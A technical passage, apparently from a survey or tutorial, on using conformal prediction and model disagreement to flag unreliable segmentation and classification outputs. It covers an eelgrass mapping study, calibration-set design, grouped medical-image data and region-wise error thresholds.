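This scaling keeps the coverage guarantee. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) proves this for intervals, and the same proof works for labels. If the team fixes the models, V and a before using the calibration set, the scaled score is a nonconformity score, so the rank argument applies to it. The new example's scaled score, computed with its true label, is therefore at most q with probability at least 1 − α. Because a(x) is positive, s(x, y)/a(x) ≤ q is equivalent to s(x, y) ≤ q · a(x), which is the condition for the true label to be in the set.

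The guarantee holds even if disagreement is unrelated to error. But λ is part of the score, so a team can't tune it on the calibration labels. For this reason, Azizi chooses the scale on a separate tuning set.

For an example with two classes, eelgrass and other, take λ = 3 and q = 0.233, and let V run from 0 to 1. Without scaling, take q = 0.317, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.683. (Both values of q come from the eelgrass study below.)

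| Pixel | p(eelgrass) | V | Unscaled set | Probability needed after scaling | Scaled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.95 | 0.02 | eelgrass | 0.753 | eelgrass |
| Contested | 0.60 | 0.60 | empty | 0.348 | eelgrass, other |

The contested pixel gets a flag with or without scaling. Scaling replaced a set that was certain to miss the true label with one that is certain to contain it, but it added no information about the pixel.

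### Reading a flag from a set

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, study this kind of flag for two classes. Their system accepts an output when the set holds exactly one label and rejects it otherwise. An empty set always misses the truth and a two-label set never does, so:

share of all outputs that are accepted and wrong = share of sets that miss the truth − share of sets that are empty

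Coverage of at least 1 − α therefore keeps the undetected-failure rate at or below α, but it doesn't guarantee the same limit for selective risk. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also found that earlier papers had computed the error rate of accepted labels without accounting for random variation in the calibration set, so those rates were approximately correct only for large calibration sets.

With two classes and the score 1 − p, the difference between an empty set and a two-label set doesn't show whether an input is unfamiliar or ambiguous. The two probabilities add up to 1, so when the cut-off is above 0.5, a set is empty when neither label reaches it, which means that both average probabilities are close to 0.5. When the cut-off is below 0.5, the same pixels get two labels instead. Without scaling, the flag is a threshold on the models' average confidence. If all the models gave an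 unfamiliar plant a probability of 0.99 for eelgrass, it would get a single label and no flag.

Some programs replace an empty set with the most likely label. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) points out that this preserves coverage, because adding a label cannot remove the true one. But the replacement also removes the flag, so in the example above, the unscaled set for the contested pixel would become {eelgrass} and the system would accept it.

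Set size is also a coarse measure of uncertainty. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) notes that set size has only about K levels when there are K classes, and uses conformal confidence as a continuous alternative. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues define conformal confidence as 1 minus the smallest error level at which the set has a single label. A reviewer with 500 two-label pixels could use it to decide which to check first.

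No choice of score can make the sets small if the labels are hard to predict. *Tilted Mondrian* includes a lower bound on the average set size, with empty sets counted as one label. For two classes that are equally likely at every pixel and α = 0.1, the bound is about 1.44 labels. Scaling the score by disagreement can only move the extra labels to different pixels.

### The eelgrass study

Murphy's *Adaptive Conformal Sets Under Distribution Shift* tests disagreement-scaled sets on drone images of eelgrass in Morro Bay, California. The work is a university presentation and has not been peer reviewed. People who restore eelgrass, an underwater plant that stabilises the seabed and stores carbon, need maps they can compare from year to year. But tides, light and water clarity change between surveys, so a model can be confident but wrong on images from a new year.

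The ensemble had six models from three families of architecture. Some had trained on images from 2021 alone and others on images from 2018 to 2021. Murphy calibrated on 2021 data and tested on 1,000 points in the 2022 images that people had labelled. There were two scaled versions. The linear one divides the score by 1 + λV, and the nonparametric one divides it by a curve, estimated from the 2021 calibration data, of how the score varies with disagreement. At α = 0.1, the results were:

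| Score | Coverage, 2021 | Coverage, 2022 | Eelgrass points, 2022 | Other points, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.780 | 0.914 |
| Linear, λ = 3 | 0.90 | 0.901 | 0.839 | 0.943 |
| Nonparametric | 0.90 | 0.906 | 0.847 | 0.946 |

Scaling restored overall coverage in 2022. It also helped on the eelgrass points, although coverage there stayed well below 90%. As Murphy acknowledges, none of the 2022 figures is guaranteed, because the data had changed since calibration.

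The linear result depends on how Murphy chose λ. The slides describe a grid search that balanced coverage against the share of single-label sets, but don't specify which data it used. Coverage in 2021 was 0.90 for every λ from 0.5 to 4, so it gave no reason to prefer one value. In 2022, coverage was 0.891 at λ = 2, 0.901 at λ = 3 and 0.908 at λ = 4, and the plot of coverage and single-label share against λ uses the 2022 points. If the choice came from that plot, λ = 3 was picked because it reached the target on the test data, and 0.901 is not a held-out test result. The method would also need labels from the new year, which it is supposed to avoid.

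The nonparametric version has no λ to choose, so its 0.906 is better evidence. But if the same calibration points were used for both its curve and its threshold, the exact proof fails even for 2021. The practical effect is probably small with many calibration pixels and a smooth curve.

### Better coverage, weaker flag

Murphy's tables also give the share of 2022 sets that were empty, held one label or held two, so the equation for accepted errors shows how the sets would have worked as a flag. Without scaling at α = 0.1, 14.0% of sets missed the truth and 7.3% were empty. The other 6.7% were single wrong labels, which the system would have accepted. The same arithmetic for all three error levels gives:

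| α | Score | Coverage | Points flagged | Points accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Unscaled | 86.0% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | Nonparametric | 90.6% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.05 | Unscaled | 91.9% | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.05 | Nonparametric | 94.4% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.025 | Unscaled | 94.9% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| 0.025 | Nonparametric | 97.2% | 34.6% | 2.5% |

At α = 0.1, scaling improved coverage but made the flag less effective. With scaling, the system would have flagged 37 fewer of the 1,000 points and accepted 19 more errors. The linear version was in between, with 6.2% of points flagged and 7.4% accepted but wrong. Coverage rose partly because sets that had been empty, and so counted as errors, now held one or two labels.

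In the unscaled rows, tightening α from 0.1 to 0.05 cut the flagged share from 7.3% to 4.1%, although a stricter level should make a system more cautious. The stricter level lowers the probability a label needs to enter the set, and as this cut-off falls towards 0.5, fewer sets are empty. At exactly 0.5, every pixel gets one label (apart from exact ties), so there is nothing to flag. Flags return only when the cut-off drops below 0.5 and some sets contain two labels.

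Scaling can take a single pixel along the same path. With λ = 3 and q = 0.233, suppose the average probability of eelgrass is 0.60:

| V | Probability needed | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.767 | empty |
| 0.3 | 0.557 | eelgrass |
| 0.6 | 0.348 | eelgrass, other |

A moderate amount of disagreement removes the flag that the pixel would have had if all the models had agreed on 0.60. Sometimes that is the right outcome. Murphy shows an eelgrass point for which the unscaled and linear sets were empty and the nonparametric set was {eelgrass}. But a flag that switches off as disagreement grows, and then on again, is a poor flag. Conformal risk control can't repair it either, because accepted errors can rise as the sets grow. (V in these examples is on an assumed scale. Murphy doesn't state the one used, but it can't be the plain variance of the probabilities, because that is too small to produce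 any two-label sets with these settings.)

A fairer comparison holds the reviewers' workload fixed. The unscaled score at α = 0.025 and the nonparametric score at α = 0.05 both flag about 13% of points, and they accept 5.1% and 5.2% of points that are wrong. When about 4% of points are flagged, the unscaled score accepts 8.1% that are wrong, and the nonparametric score, which flags slightly fewer points, accepts 8.6%. So this study shows no benefit from scaling by disagreement for finding errors.

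One likely reason is that the average probability already reflects much of the disagreement. If every model outputs 0 or 1 and the average is p̄, the variance is p̄(1 − p̄), so including it in the score adds no information. Disagreement can help only where the models give intermediate probabilities.

Murphy treats a larger share of single-label sets as a gain in efficiency, and *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds a nonconformity score that trades average set size against that share. This makes sense when the prediction set is itself the final output. But when a team uses the set to flag outputs for review, each additional single-label set is another output that nobody checks, so the team should compare scores by how many errors go unreviewed at the same number of reviews.

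### Intervals that widen with disagreement

When the predicted value is a number, such as the width of a lesion or the rent of a flat, the prediction set is an interval. Azizi trains separate predictors on different sources of information about the same item, such as a table, a text and photographs. The disagreement d is the standard deviation of their predictions, and the scale is √(1 + γd²), where γ comes from the tuning set. The target coverage was 95%.

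Across 60 runs on four datasets, scaled intervals were narrower on average than unscaled ones in 39, equally wide in 13 and wider in 8. The gain was small, at about 3.5% for Swiss rental listings and between 0% and 2% for the other three datasets. Overall coverage stayed at about 94.9%, but scaling spread the errors more evenly. In the one-third of cases with the most disagreement, coverage was 92.3% without scaling and 93.7% with it. Calibrating a separate threshold for each third raised coverage in that group to 94.8% but also widened the intervals.

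Azizi also sets negative scores to zero. Otherwise, when the original intervals are too wide, calibration can produce a negative correction that shrinks them. Because this correction is multiplied by a scale that grows with disagreement, the intervals with the most disagreement would shrink the most.

An interval's width avoids the on-and-off problem of two-class sets because it always grows with the disagreement d. But for a single predicted value, the width is 2q√(1 + γd²), so flagging the widest 10% of intervals flags the 10% of items with the highest disagreement. Calibration doesn't change this ranking, but it adds a scale in real units. A clinic can decide to review every lesion whose 95% interval is wider than 5 mm, which is easier to justify than a limit on a standard deviation.

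### Combining the models before calibration

Merging several masks into one probability map and calibrating it also brings disagreement into the prediction sets. Renjie He (2026) does this in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* with STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates both the true mask and each person's accuracy from several people's masks of one image. Pixels whose calibrated set contains both labels form an ambiguous band for an expert to review. The same could be done with masks from several models.

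| Target coverage | Measured coverage | Share of pixels in the band (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.3% | 16.8% ± 22.1% |
| 90% | 91.7% | 3.1% ± 5.9% |
| 80% | 82.7% | 0.2% ± 1.0% |

The coverage matches the theory, but the workload at 95% varies so much between runs that a clinic could not plan for it. The test was also easy, because the images were synthetic ellipses and the simulated raters made independent errors, so there were few shared errors for the band to miss. STAPLE did badly in other experiments in the paper. With an object covering about 5% of the image, its Dice was 0.28, against 0.84 for a majority vote, and the modified version used for the band did no better. The paper recommends majority voting as the default for up to ten raters.

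It also claims that no pixel can have an empty set, which is true only if the probability threshold for including a label is at most 0.5. At a loose target such as 80%, the threshold may well be higher, and the most contested pixels would then have empty sets and drop out of the band. A flag based on this method should include pixels with empty sets as well as those whose sets contain both labels.

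Alvarez and Roman-Rangel (2025), in *Aggregating Image Segmentation Predictions with Probabilistic Risk Control Guarantees*, combine several models to get a better mask. They trained two identical networks on separate parts of a polyp dataset from six medical centres and calibrated on 465 other images. For each of five weightings of the two networks' probabilities, they used Learn then Test to find pixel thresholds that keep the average share of missed polyp pixels below a chosen limit. They divided the allowed probability of error, δ, by five to cover all the weightings. With equal weights, the share of healthy pixels wrongly marked as polyp was about half that of either network alone at the same limit.

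The second experiment used voting to segment brain tumours. When more votes were needed to mark a pixel, each voter's threshold had to be looser to keep missed tumour pixels within the limit. The five voters were different blends of the same two networks, so their votes were far from independent. Both experiments output a single mask, which doesn't show a reviewer which images the networks disagreed on.

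Keeping one set per model preserves that information. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) divides the error level among several scores, builds a set from each and keeps only the labels that appear in every set. With two models at 5% each, the combined set omits the true label at most 10% of the time. If one model's set is {eelgrass} and the other's is {other}, the combined set is empty, which directly shows that the models disagree. An empty set always omits the true label, so at most 10% of outputs can get this flag if the data are exchangeable.

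### Sets of whole masks

A set of labels for each pixel can be misleading about the mask as a whole. Suppose models disagree about whether an animal is a sheep or a cow. Separate sets allow both labels at each of its pixels, so they also allow an animal that is a patchwork of the two. Viti, Karabelas and Holler (2025), in *CONSIGN*, argue that ignoring these links between pixels makes the sets larger than they need to be. Their method starts from several outputs for one image, which can come from an ensemble:

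1. Average the outputs and find the two to five main patterns in which they differ from the average. One pattern might be "the whole animal changes from sheep to cow".
2. Allow masks made from the average plus a limited amount of each pattern, with wider limits for patterns that vary more.
3. On the calibration set, widen all the limits together until enough images have an allowed mask that matches the reference to a chosen accuracy.

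The allowed masks then change whole regions at a time, and a team could flag an image when its masks differ too much from one another. The method can still fail when the outputs share an error. If every output misses an object, the patterns may all omit it too, and widening the set will not recover it. If this happens for too many calibration images, the procedure reaches its maximum setting and stops without a result, so the user at least knows that something is wrong.

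### Valid sets that carry no information

*Beyond Morphological Dilation*, by Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga, shows how a prediction set can meet its coverage target and still be useless. They used 1,239 brain scans, one trained model and α = 0.1. Like Mossina and Friedrich, they widened each predicted mask in rounds. The nonconformity score was the number of rounds needed to contain the whole tumour. If 20 rounds were not enough, often because the model had missed a separate spot of tumour, they recorded a score of 20.

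For the whole-tumour masks, 15.7% of scans reached this cap of 20. That is more than α, so the calibrated threshold was also 20 in each of 100 random splits. No score can exceed the cap, so the formal coverage was 100%. But the widened masks contained the whole tumour in only 84.2% of test scans, a figure Vargas and colleagues call operational coverage. The theorem still holds, but it only guarantees how often the capped score falls within the threshold, not how often the mask contains the whole tumour.

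Including every pixel above a calibrated probability had the opposite problem, producing sets that were far too large. Operational coverage was 90.0%, and the paper gives the average set volume as 8,910 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). The unit must be thousands of voxels, because a scan in this collection has 240 × 240 × 155, or 8.93 million. The average set therefore contained 99.8% of the scan. A flag that sends patients to review when their set exceeds a width limit would send nearly all of them.

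Vargas and colleagues got much smaller sets, under 6% of the scan, by letting the margin spread faster through voxels the model scores as likely tumour, so that it can reach separate spots without a cap. Whole-tumour coverage stayed at 90.0%. A further version splits α between two statements: that the margin contains all the tumour parts the model detected, and that the parts it missed make up no more than a calibrated share of the tumour. That share was 0.64% for the whole tumour. For the enhancing tumour, which lights up with contrast dye, it was 1.31%, although the model missed at least one separate spot in 46% of scans.

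Widening every mask by the same number of rounds cannot flag a scan, because every scan gets the same margin. Dividing the score by disagreement would make the margins differ between scans. If a second model detected a spot that the first had missed, the margin would grow and might prompt a reviewer to look, but if both models missed it, the scan would get one of the narrower margins.

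## Building the calibration set

Every guarantee so far depends on labelled examples that are exchangeable with the outputs the system will process later. If a team builds a calibration set that doesn't meet this condition, the formulas still return a threshold, but the team cannot tell from the threshold alone that the guarantee no longer holds.

### The procedure

1. Fix the models, the disagreement score, the limit that defines a failure, and the error rate to bound. Fix the image resizing and the rule for ties too, because they also affect the scores.
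2. Draw cases at random from the stream of images that the system will serve.
3. Remove any case that played a part in training or tuning, along with every other image of the same patient.
4. Run the frozen models on the remaining cases, and have experts label them without seeing the scores.
5. Compute the threshold once.
6. Measure the error rates on a separate test set.
7. Go back to step 4 whenever a model changes.

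For example, *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) used 65% of its images for training, 10% for design choices, 12.5% for calibration and 12.5% for the final test.

Step 2 is easy to skip because public datasets already come with labels. But the polyp images in Gupta and Singla's study all contained a polyp, so a threshold calibrated on them would carry no guarantee for a full colonoscopy video. Testing on the other half of the same dataset wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two halves are exchangeable and the measured error rates would look right.

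A new primary model fails on different images, and a new model of either kind changes the disagreement scores, so the old threshold loses its guarantee. The reference labels remain usable, so recalibration may require only computing time. But if the new model was trained on the calibration images, the team needs new ones. And if experts labelled images in order of rising disagreement and stopped at the 10th failure, as the rule for undetected failures allows, the new model changes that order and the experts will have to label more images.

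### A million pixels from ten patients

Pixels of one scan share a patient and a scanner, so a model that does badly at one pixel probably does badly at its neighbours too. The same is true of slices from one patient and frames from one video. A rough formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If N examples come in groups of m, and two examples from the same group have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth about

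N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples. Take ten patients with 100,000 pixels each. With ρ = 0.1, the million pixels are worth about 100 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.5 about 20.

Conformal prediction can handle grouped data if it gives each group equal weight. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, assume that the groups are exchangeable and that the examples within each group are exchangeable. With K calibration groups, they give each group a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its examples. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score representing the new group. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α. Coverage for an example from a new group is then at least 1 − α. If no two groups share a score, it is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

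Each of the ten patients has a weight of 1/11. At α = 0.1, the threshold must cover a total weight of 0.9, which is 9.9 of the ten patients' shares, so it lies at the 99th percentile of the pixel scores. Treating the million pixels as independent would put it at the 90th. At α = 0.05, the threshold must cover 95% of the weight, but the ten patients together have only 10/11, or about 91%, so the threshold is infinite however many pixels each scan has.

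Using one score or loss per scan is simpler. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) do this to limit how much of each organ a model misses. They compute the share of the organ's voxels that the mask leaves out, so each scan contributes one number per organ.

If patients have several scans, or videos have thousands of frames, a team can pick one scan per patient or one frame per video at random and apply the ordinary rule. *Conformal Prediction* (2024), a review of conformal methods for different kinds of data, calls this "subsampling once". It wastes data, but the standard proof applies.

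Both approaches weight every patient equally, which may not be what a hospital wants. Suppose 90 patients have one scan each, and the system accepts no failures among them. Another 10 patients have 20 scans each, and the system accepts failures on 10% of those scans. The undetected-failure rate is 1% averaged over patients but 20/290, or 6.9%, averaged over scans.

Related images also have to stay together when a team divides its data. The breast-screening study *TRUST* (2026) keeps all images of a case in the same fold. This is impossible without patient identifiers. Paul and colleagues used a public set of 780 breast ultrasound images from 600 women, which doesn't record which images belong to the same woman. They searched automatically for near-duplicates, found 17 images in eight groups, and put those in the training data. But such a search can't recognise different views of the same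 patient, so their guarantee for this dataset depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

### What a larger calibration set buys

The coverage guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but a team usually has only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the guarantee as fixing the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. The lower tail of that distribution gives the chance of drawing a calibration set that yields unusually low coverage.

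The distribution is easy to derive if the examples are independent and no scores tie. Replace each calibration score by the share of the population that scores lower. The n scores become n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of them. This number follows a Beta distribution:

coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), with l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

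With n calibration examples, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), a formula that also appears in a theorem from Angelopoulos and colleagues. For α = 0.1, this is about 3 percentage points at n = 100 and 0.95 percentage points at n = 1,000. Halving it takes about four times as many examples.

With 100 examples, about one calibration set in 18 gives coverage below 85%. With 1,000, about 96% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) points out that the distribution of coverage depends only on α and n, so a team can choose the size of the calibration set before training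 any model.

The same calculation applies to a flag, except that n counts only the examples used to set the threshold. In the earlier example, 1,000 images gave 940 acceptable outputs and 60 failures. The false-flag rate, bounded at 5% using the acceptable outputs, has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points for the missed-failure rate, which is bounded at 10% using only the 60 failures.

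A very small calibration set can meet the formal requirement, but the true missed-failure rate then depends heavily on which failures the set happens to contain. A 5% bound on missed failures requires at least 19 failures, and with exactly 19, the threshold is the lowest of their disagreement scores. The true missed-failure rate is then above 5% for 38% of calibration sets (0.95¹⁹) and above 10% for 14% of them. If 5% of outputs fail, finding 19 failures takes about 380 labelled images on average, and a team that wants a 90% chance of finding them should plan to label about 500. The team can stop at the 19th failure without weakening the bound, provided it labels the images in random order, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on the disagreement scores.

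A guarantee that holds for most calibration sets needs more data than one that holds only on average. Adhikary and colleagues wanted the average missed share of an organ to stay below a limit for at least 90% of calibration sets. One standard method needed at least 45 scans for a limit of 5% and 22 for a limit of 10%, while conformal risk control, which guarantees the limit only on average, needed 19 and 9. These minimums don't depend on the model. Even if the model misses nothing in n calibration scans, the true average missed share could still plausibly be 5% until 0.95ⁿ falls below 10%, which first happens at n = 45.

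As with the 20 images in Gaillochet and colleagues' study, exceeding the minimum calibration set size wasn't enough. When Adhikary and colleagues cut their set from 236 scans to 59, with a limit of 5%, the number of organs whose threshold marked almost the whole scan rose from 3 to 8 of 12.

The final test set is finite, which adds noise to the measured coverage. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the resulting distribution, which is wider than the Beta distribution. With α = 0.1, 1,000 calibration images and 100 test images, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points, so a result of 87% does not indicate a bug. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest checking the code by storing all the scores, splitting them randomly into calibration and test halves at least 100 times, and confirming that average coverage is close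 to 1 − α. This check can't detect a calibration set that came from the wrong stream.

### Fold models that have seen the answers

If a team calibrates its five fold models on the images it has already labelled, the models will agree more than they will on new images. Four of the five models trained on each labelled image, and networks fit their training images closely.

If the calibration set includes images that most of the models trained on, the effect depends on which error the threshold is meant to bound. If it bounds false flags, the calibration scores are too low, so the threshold is too low and the system flags too many acceptable outputs. If it bounds undetected failures, the combined mask seldom fails on those images, so the calibration set contains too few failures and the rule accepts too many outputs.

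Taking the primary mask from the one model that didn't train on the image still biases calibration if the other four models act as referees. Those four trained on the image's reference label, so their masks resemble it and differ from the primary mask wherever that mask is wrong. Disagreement therefore detects errors better in calibration than on new images, which none of the models trained on. Failures on new images get lower scores than they did in calibration, and the system misses more of them than the bound allows.

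The clean solution is to calibrate on images that no model has trained on. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three networks on one fixed part of a brain-tumour dataset, changing only the random seed. None of the three had trained on the remaining 271 cases, so their disagreement on those cases was a fair sample of their disagreement on new cases from the same source. Shet, Liang and Zhang also had five cross-validation fold models but didn't use them to measure uncertainty because of overlap in the training data. Each extra network took about 29 hours to train on a data-centre graphics card.

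Where data are too scarce for that, *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) describes a way to reuse the training data. The method trains many models on random samples drawn with replacement and, for each image, combines only the models that weren't trained on it. Each sample leaves out a given image about 37% of the time, so training 20 models gives about 7 to combine per image. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation gives only one such model per image, so it can't measure disagreement.

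*TRUST* also reuses all its data, but for the predictions of single models. It predicts each case with a model that wasn't trained on it, pools the predictions from all five folds, and then divides the cases into one part for choosing the threshold and another for evaluating it. A guarantee from such pooled predictions doesn't formally carry over to a system that averages all five models. Adhikary and colleagues had this mismatch and measured its effect by running one fold model instead of the average. The missed share of an organ changed by 0.2 percentage points on average and by at most 0.6. These small changes are reassuring for thresholds on a model's probabilities, but they are weak evidence about thresholds on disagreement, which depends directly on how the models differ.

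### Labels that exist only for flagged outputs

Once a flag is in use, reviewers produce new labels every day as part of their normal work, but only for flagged outputs. Paul and colleagues prove that a team can calibrate on cases selected by a property of each case, such as containing an error. The guarantee then covers only future cases with that property, so calibrating on failures that an old flag caught gives a guarantee only for failures that the same flag would catch.

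In the earlier example, the flag for undetected failures caught 51 of the 60 failures. Suppose the team recalibrates on these 51, aiming to miss at most 10% of failures. The new threshold is the 5th smallest of their scores, so the flag now misses 4 of them as well as the 9 it missed before, or 13 of 60 (22%). If the team repeats this a year later with the 47 failures that the new flag caught, it misses 16 of 60 (27%). The threshold rises each time, yet the system appears to meet its target on the labelled data.

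To prevent this, a team has to choose the calibration cases at random before the system flags any outputs, and label every case chosen. A small check of accepted outputs is a poor substitute. With 9 failures among 800 accepted outputs, a random check of 100 would find about one failure.

### Experts who disagree

Whether a mask counts as a failure can depend on who drew the reference label. Suppose one expert outlines 100 pixels and another outlines only the inner 60, while the model's mask covers 45 pixels, all inside both outlines. The mask's Dice score is 0.86 against the smaller outline and 0.62 against the larger one. If the failure limit is 0.7, the mask fails only against the larger outline.

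Datasets resolve differences between annotators in several ways. Of the three that Kirscher and colleagues used, the pelvic MRI scans have a reference that experts drew by hand, the CT scans combine three readers with the STAPLE algorithm, and the retina photographs use a majority vote of six. A team has to choose its method before calibration, and the guarantee then applies to that kind of reference, so a bound on failures against a majority vote doesn't limit how often a particular surgeon will object to a mask.

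Extra readers don't add examples, so 749 photographs with six labels each still count as 749 examples. Kirscher and colleagues trained on each reader's label separately, so they split the data by photograph to keep the same image from appearing in both training and validation with different labels.

Mistakes in the reference labels can also ruin a threshold. If the models are right and the label is wrong, the output counts as a failure with very low disagreement. With 60 failures and a 10% bound on misses, six such mistakes would be enough to push the threshold down until the system flags almost everything. A second reader should check every failure, under a rule fixed beforehand, because rechecking only the cases that lower the threshold would mean choosing labels by their effect on the result.

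### Tuning on the calibration set

The rule against tuning on the calibration set applies to small choices too. Mossina and Friedrich warn that even the shape used to widen a mask must be chosen using prior knowledge or the training data.

Breaking the rule can greatly increase the missed-failure rate. Suppose a team has 100 calibration failures and sets the threshold to miss at most 10% of failures. It tries 20 versions of the disagreement score and keeps the one that flags the fewest images. If the versions are equally good and differ only by independent chance, the team will select one whose threshold is too high, and its true missed-failure rate will average about 16%. Real versions resemble one another, so the increase would usually be smaller.

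Paul and colleagues avoided this by rehearsing the whole procedure on a separate development set. They randomly split that set into mock calibration and test halves 50 times, and settled the design before opening the real calibration data.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Calibrating separately within each group, such as the patients from one scanner, gives each group its own guarantee. The system has to know the group at run time, so patients can be grouped by scanner but not by true diagnosis.

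Adhikary and colleagues found that separate thresholds for each organ mattered even on scans from the same dataset as the calibration scans. With one threshold for all 12 organs, the model missed more than the allowed share for five or six of them. The threshold was stricter than necessary for easy organs and too loose for hard ones.

A separate guarantee for each scanner requires more data. If 5% of outputs fail, each scanner needs its own 380 images on average to supply 19 failures. A scanner that produces only 5% of the hospital's images would reach that number after about 7,600 images from the general stream. Sampling each scanner separately requires far fewer images, and is valid because each guarantee needs exchangeability only within its group.

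A separate guarantee for each group also doesn't guarantee that all groups will stay within their limits together. If each of 12 groups has an independent 10% chance of exceeding its limit because of an unlucky calibration, the chance that at least one does is 72%. A team can get a joint guarantee by dividing the allowed probability of error by 12. When Adhikary and colleagues did this for a missed share of 10%, the number of scans needed for useful thresholds on six easier organs rose from 25 to between 50 and 60.

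### One image, two thresholds

Groups can also be parts of an image, as in the main experiment of Paul and colleagues. They train a separate network to estimate the probability that the mask is wrong at each pixel, and the system marks the riskiest pixels for a reviewer without changing the mask. The calibration rule is ordinary conformal risk control, so the same approach would work with a map of model disagreement in place of the learned error map.

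They trained five fold models and collected each one's predictions on the images it hadn't been trained on. They trained the error network on these predictions, using the image, the object probabilities, the mask and the distance to the predicted outline. They then trained a final segmentation model on all the training images. None of the networks were trained on the calibration images.

The loss for an image was the share of its wrong pixels outside the warned area, and the limit on the average loss was 20%. A single threshold can meet this limit without helping the reviewer much. Suppose an image has 900 wrong pixels along the predicted outline and 100 in a part of the lesion that the mask missed. Warning about the outline alone gives a loss of only 10%, but a reviewer would probably have checked the outline anyway.

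Paul and colleagues therefore divided each image into a band within 5 pixels of the predicted outline and everything else. They calibrated a threshold for each region, using only the images with errors there. The test results for 325 skin images and 98 breast ultrasound images were:

| Data | Thresholds | Errors missed, all | Near the outline | Far from the outline | Warned area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
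| Skin | One | 18.1% | 13.7% | 31.8% | 9.8% |
| Skin | Two | 19.0% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 11.4% |
| Ultrasound | One | 17.9% | 11.8% | 36.4% | 15.1% |
| Ultrasound | Two | 18.8% | 17.6% | 20.9% | 20.0% |

The single threshold met its overall target on both datasets but missed about a third of the errors far from the outline. Using two thresholds brought the miss rate close to 20% in both regions and increased the warned area by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points on the two datasets. The larger area explains only part of the gain. When the researchers warned about as many pixels in each image as the two thresholds did, but chose them by risk alone, the system still missed 28.4% and 26.2% of the distant errors.

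Warnings covered much more of some images than average. With two thresholds, the most affected 5% of ultrasound images had at least 38.5% of their area under warning, compared with at least 27.2% with a single threshold.

The 20.9% for ultrasound is slightly above the 20% limit, which can happen because the guarantee holds only on average. Only 49 calibration images and 52 test images had errors far from the outline. Paul and colleagues randomly redivided the calibration and test images 500 times. The average was 19.3%, but 43% of the divisions exceeded 20%. Leaving out the extra 1 in the conformal formula raised the average to 21.4%, so the correction matters with this few images. It made less difference for the skin images (19.4% with it, 20.1% without), where 128 calibration images had errors far from the outline.

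They also tried the skin system on 200 images from another collection. With the old thresholds, the system missed 21.4% of errors near the outline and 26.2% of those far from it. They then recalibrated on 100 of the new images and tested on the other 100, repeating this with 100 random splits. The average miss rates fell to 19.1% and 19.3%, and the warned area rose from 13.9% to 16.2%. In 41% of the splits, the system still missed more than 20% of the errors far from the outline. The splits all reuse the same 200 images, so they don't show that 100 local images would be enough at another clinic.

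Replacing the segmentation model had a similar effect. When the researchers kept the old error network and recalibrated only the thresholds, the missed shares for skin images stayed below 20%, but the warned area was 12.6%, compared with 10.3% for an error network trained for the new model.

One baseline was disagreement between the five fold models, and the comparison was fair because none of them had trained on the test images. When each method could flag 10% of an image, disagreement found 26.8% of the distant errors in skin images and 20.4% in ultrasound, while the learned map found 52.6% and 42.9%. Paul and colleagues explain that the fold models vary little where they are confidently wrong, which is the shared-error problem again.

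The learned map had the same weakness to a lesser degree. In one ultrasound image, the segmentation model completely missed a small lesion, and the error network gave the area only a slightly raised risk. The lower threshold for distant errors covered part of the lesion, and the single threshold covered none of it.

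## Comparing disagreement with other uncertainty signals

In tests by Paul and colleagues, a learned error map found about twice as many distant errors as disagreement between five models did. Measuring disagreement also takes a lot of compute, because a team has to run the extra models and usually train them too. Several signals that need less compute can be used instead.

### The same bound, different workloads

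The calibration rules work with any score that the system can compute without a reference label, as long as the team fixes it before calibration. The score doesn't have to measure disagreement.

Take the earlier set of 1,000 calibration images with 60 failures, and a limit of 10% on the missed-failure rate. The threshold is the 6th smallest score among the failures, whatever the score measures. With the disagreement scores in that example, the system flagged 600 images. Now suppose that softmax entropy ranks the images differently, and its 6th-lowest failure scores higher than 700 of the 940 acceptable outputs:

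| Signal | Failures accepted | Acceptable outputs accepted | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 5 | 395 | 600 |
| Entropy | 5 | 700 | 295 |
| Random number | 5 | about 92 | about 903 |

All three flags guarantee that a new failure has at most a 9.8% chance of being accepted. They differ only in how many images reviewers must check. In this invented case, disagreement requires the most checking because the models share a few errors that get very low disagreement scores. With other models, the order could easily be reversed. A team can compare the signals on labelled images outside the final calibration set to see which requires the least checking for its own models.

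### How the alternatives work

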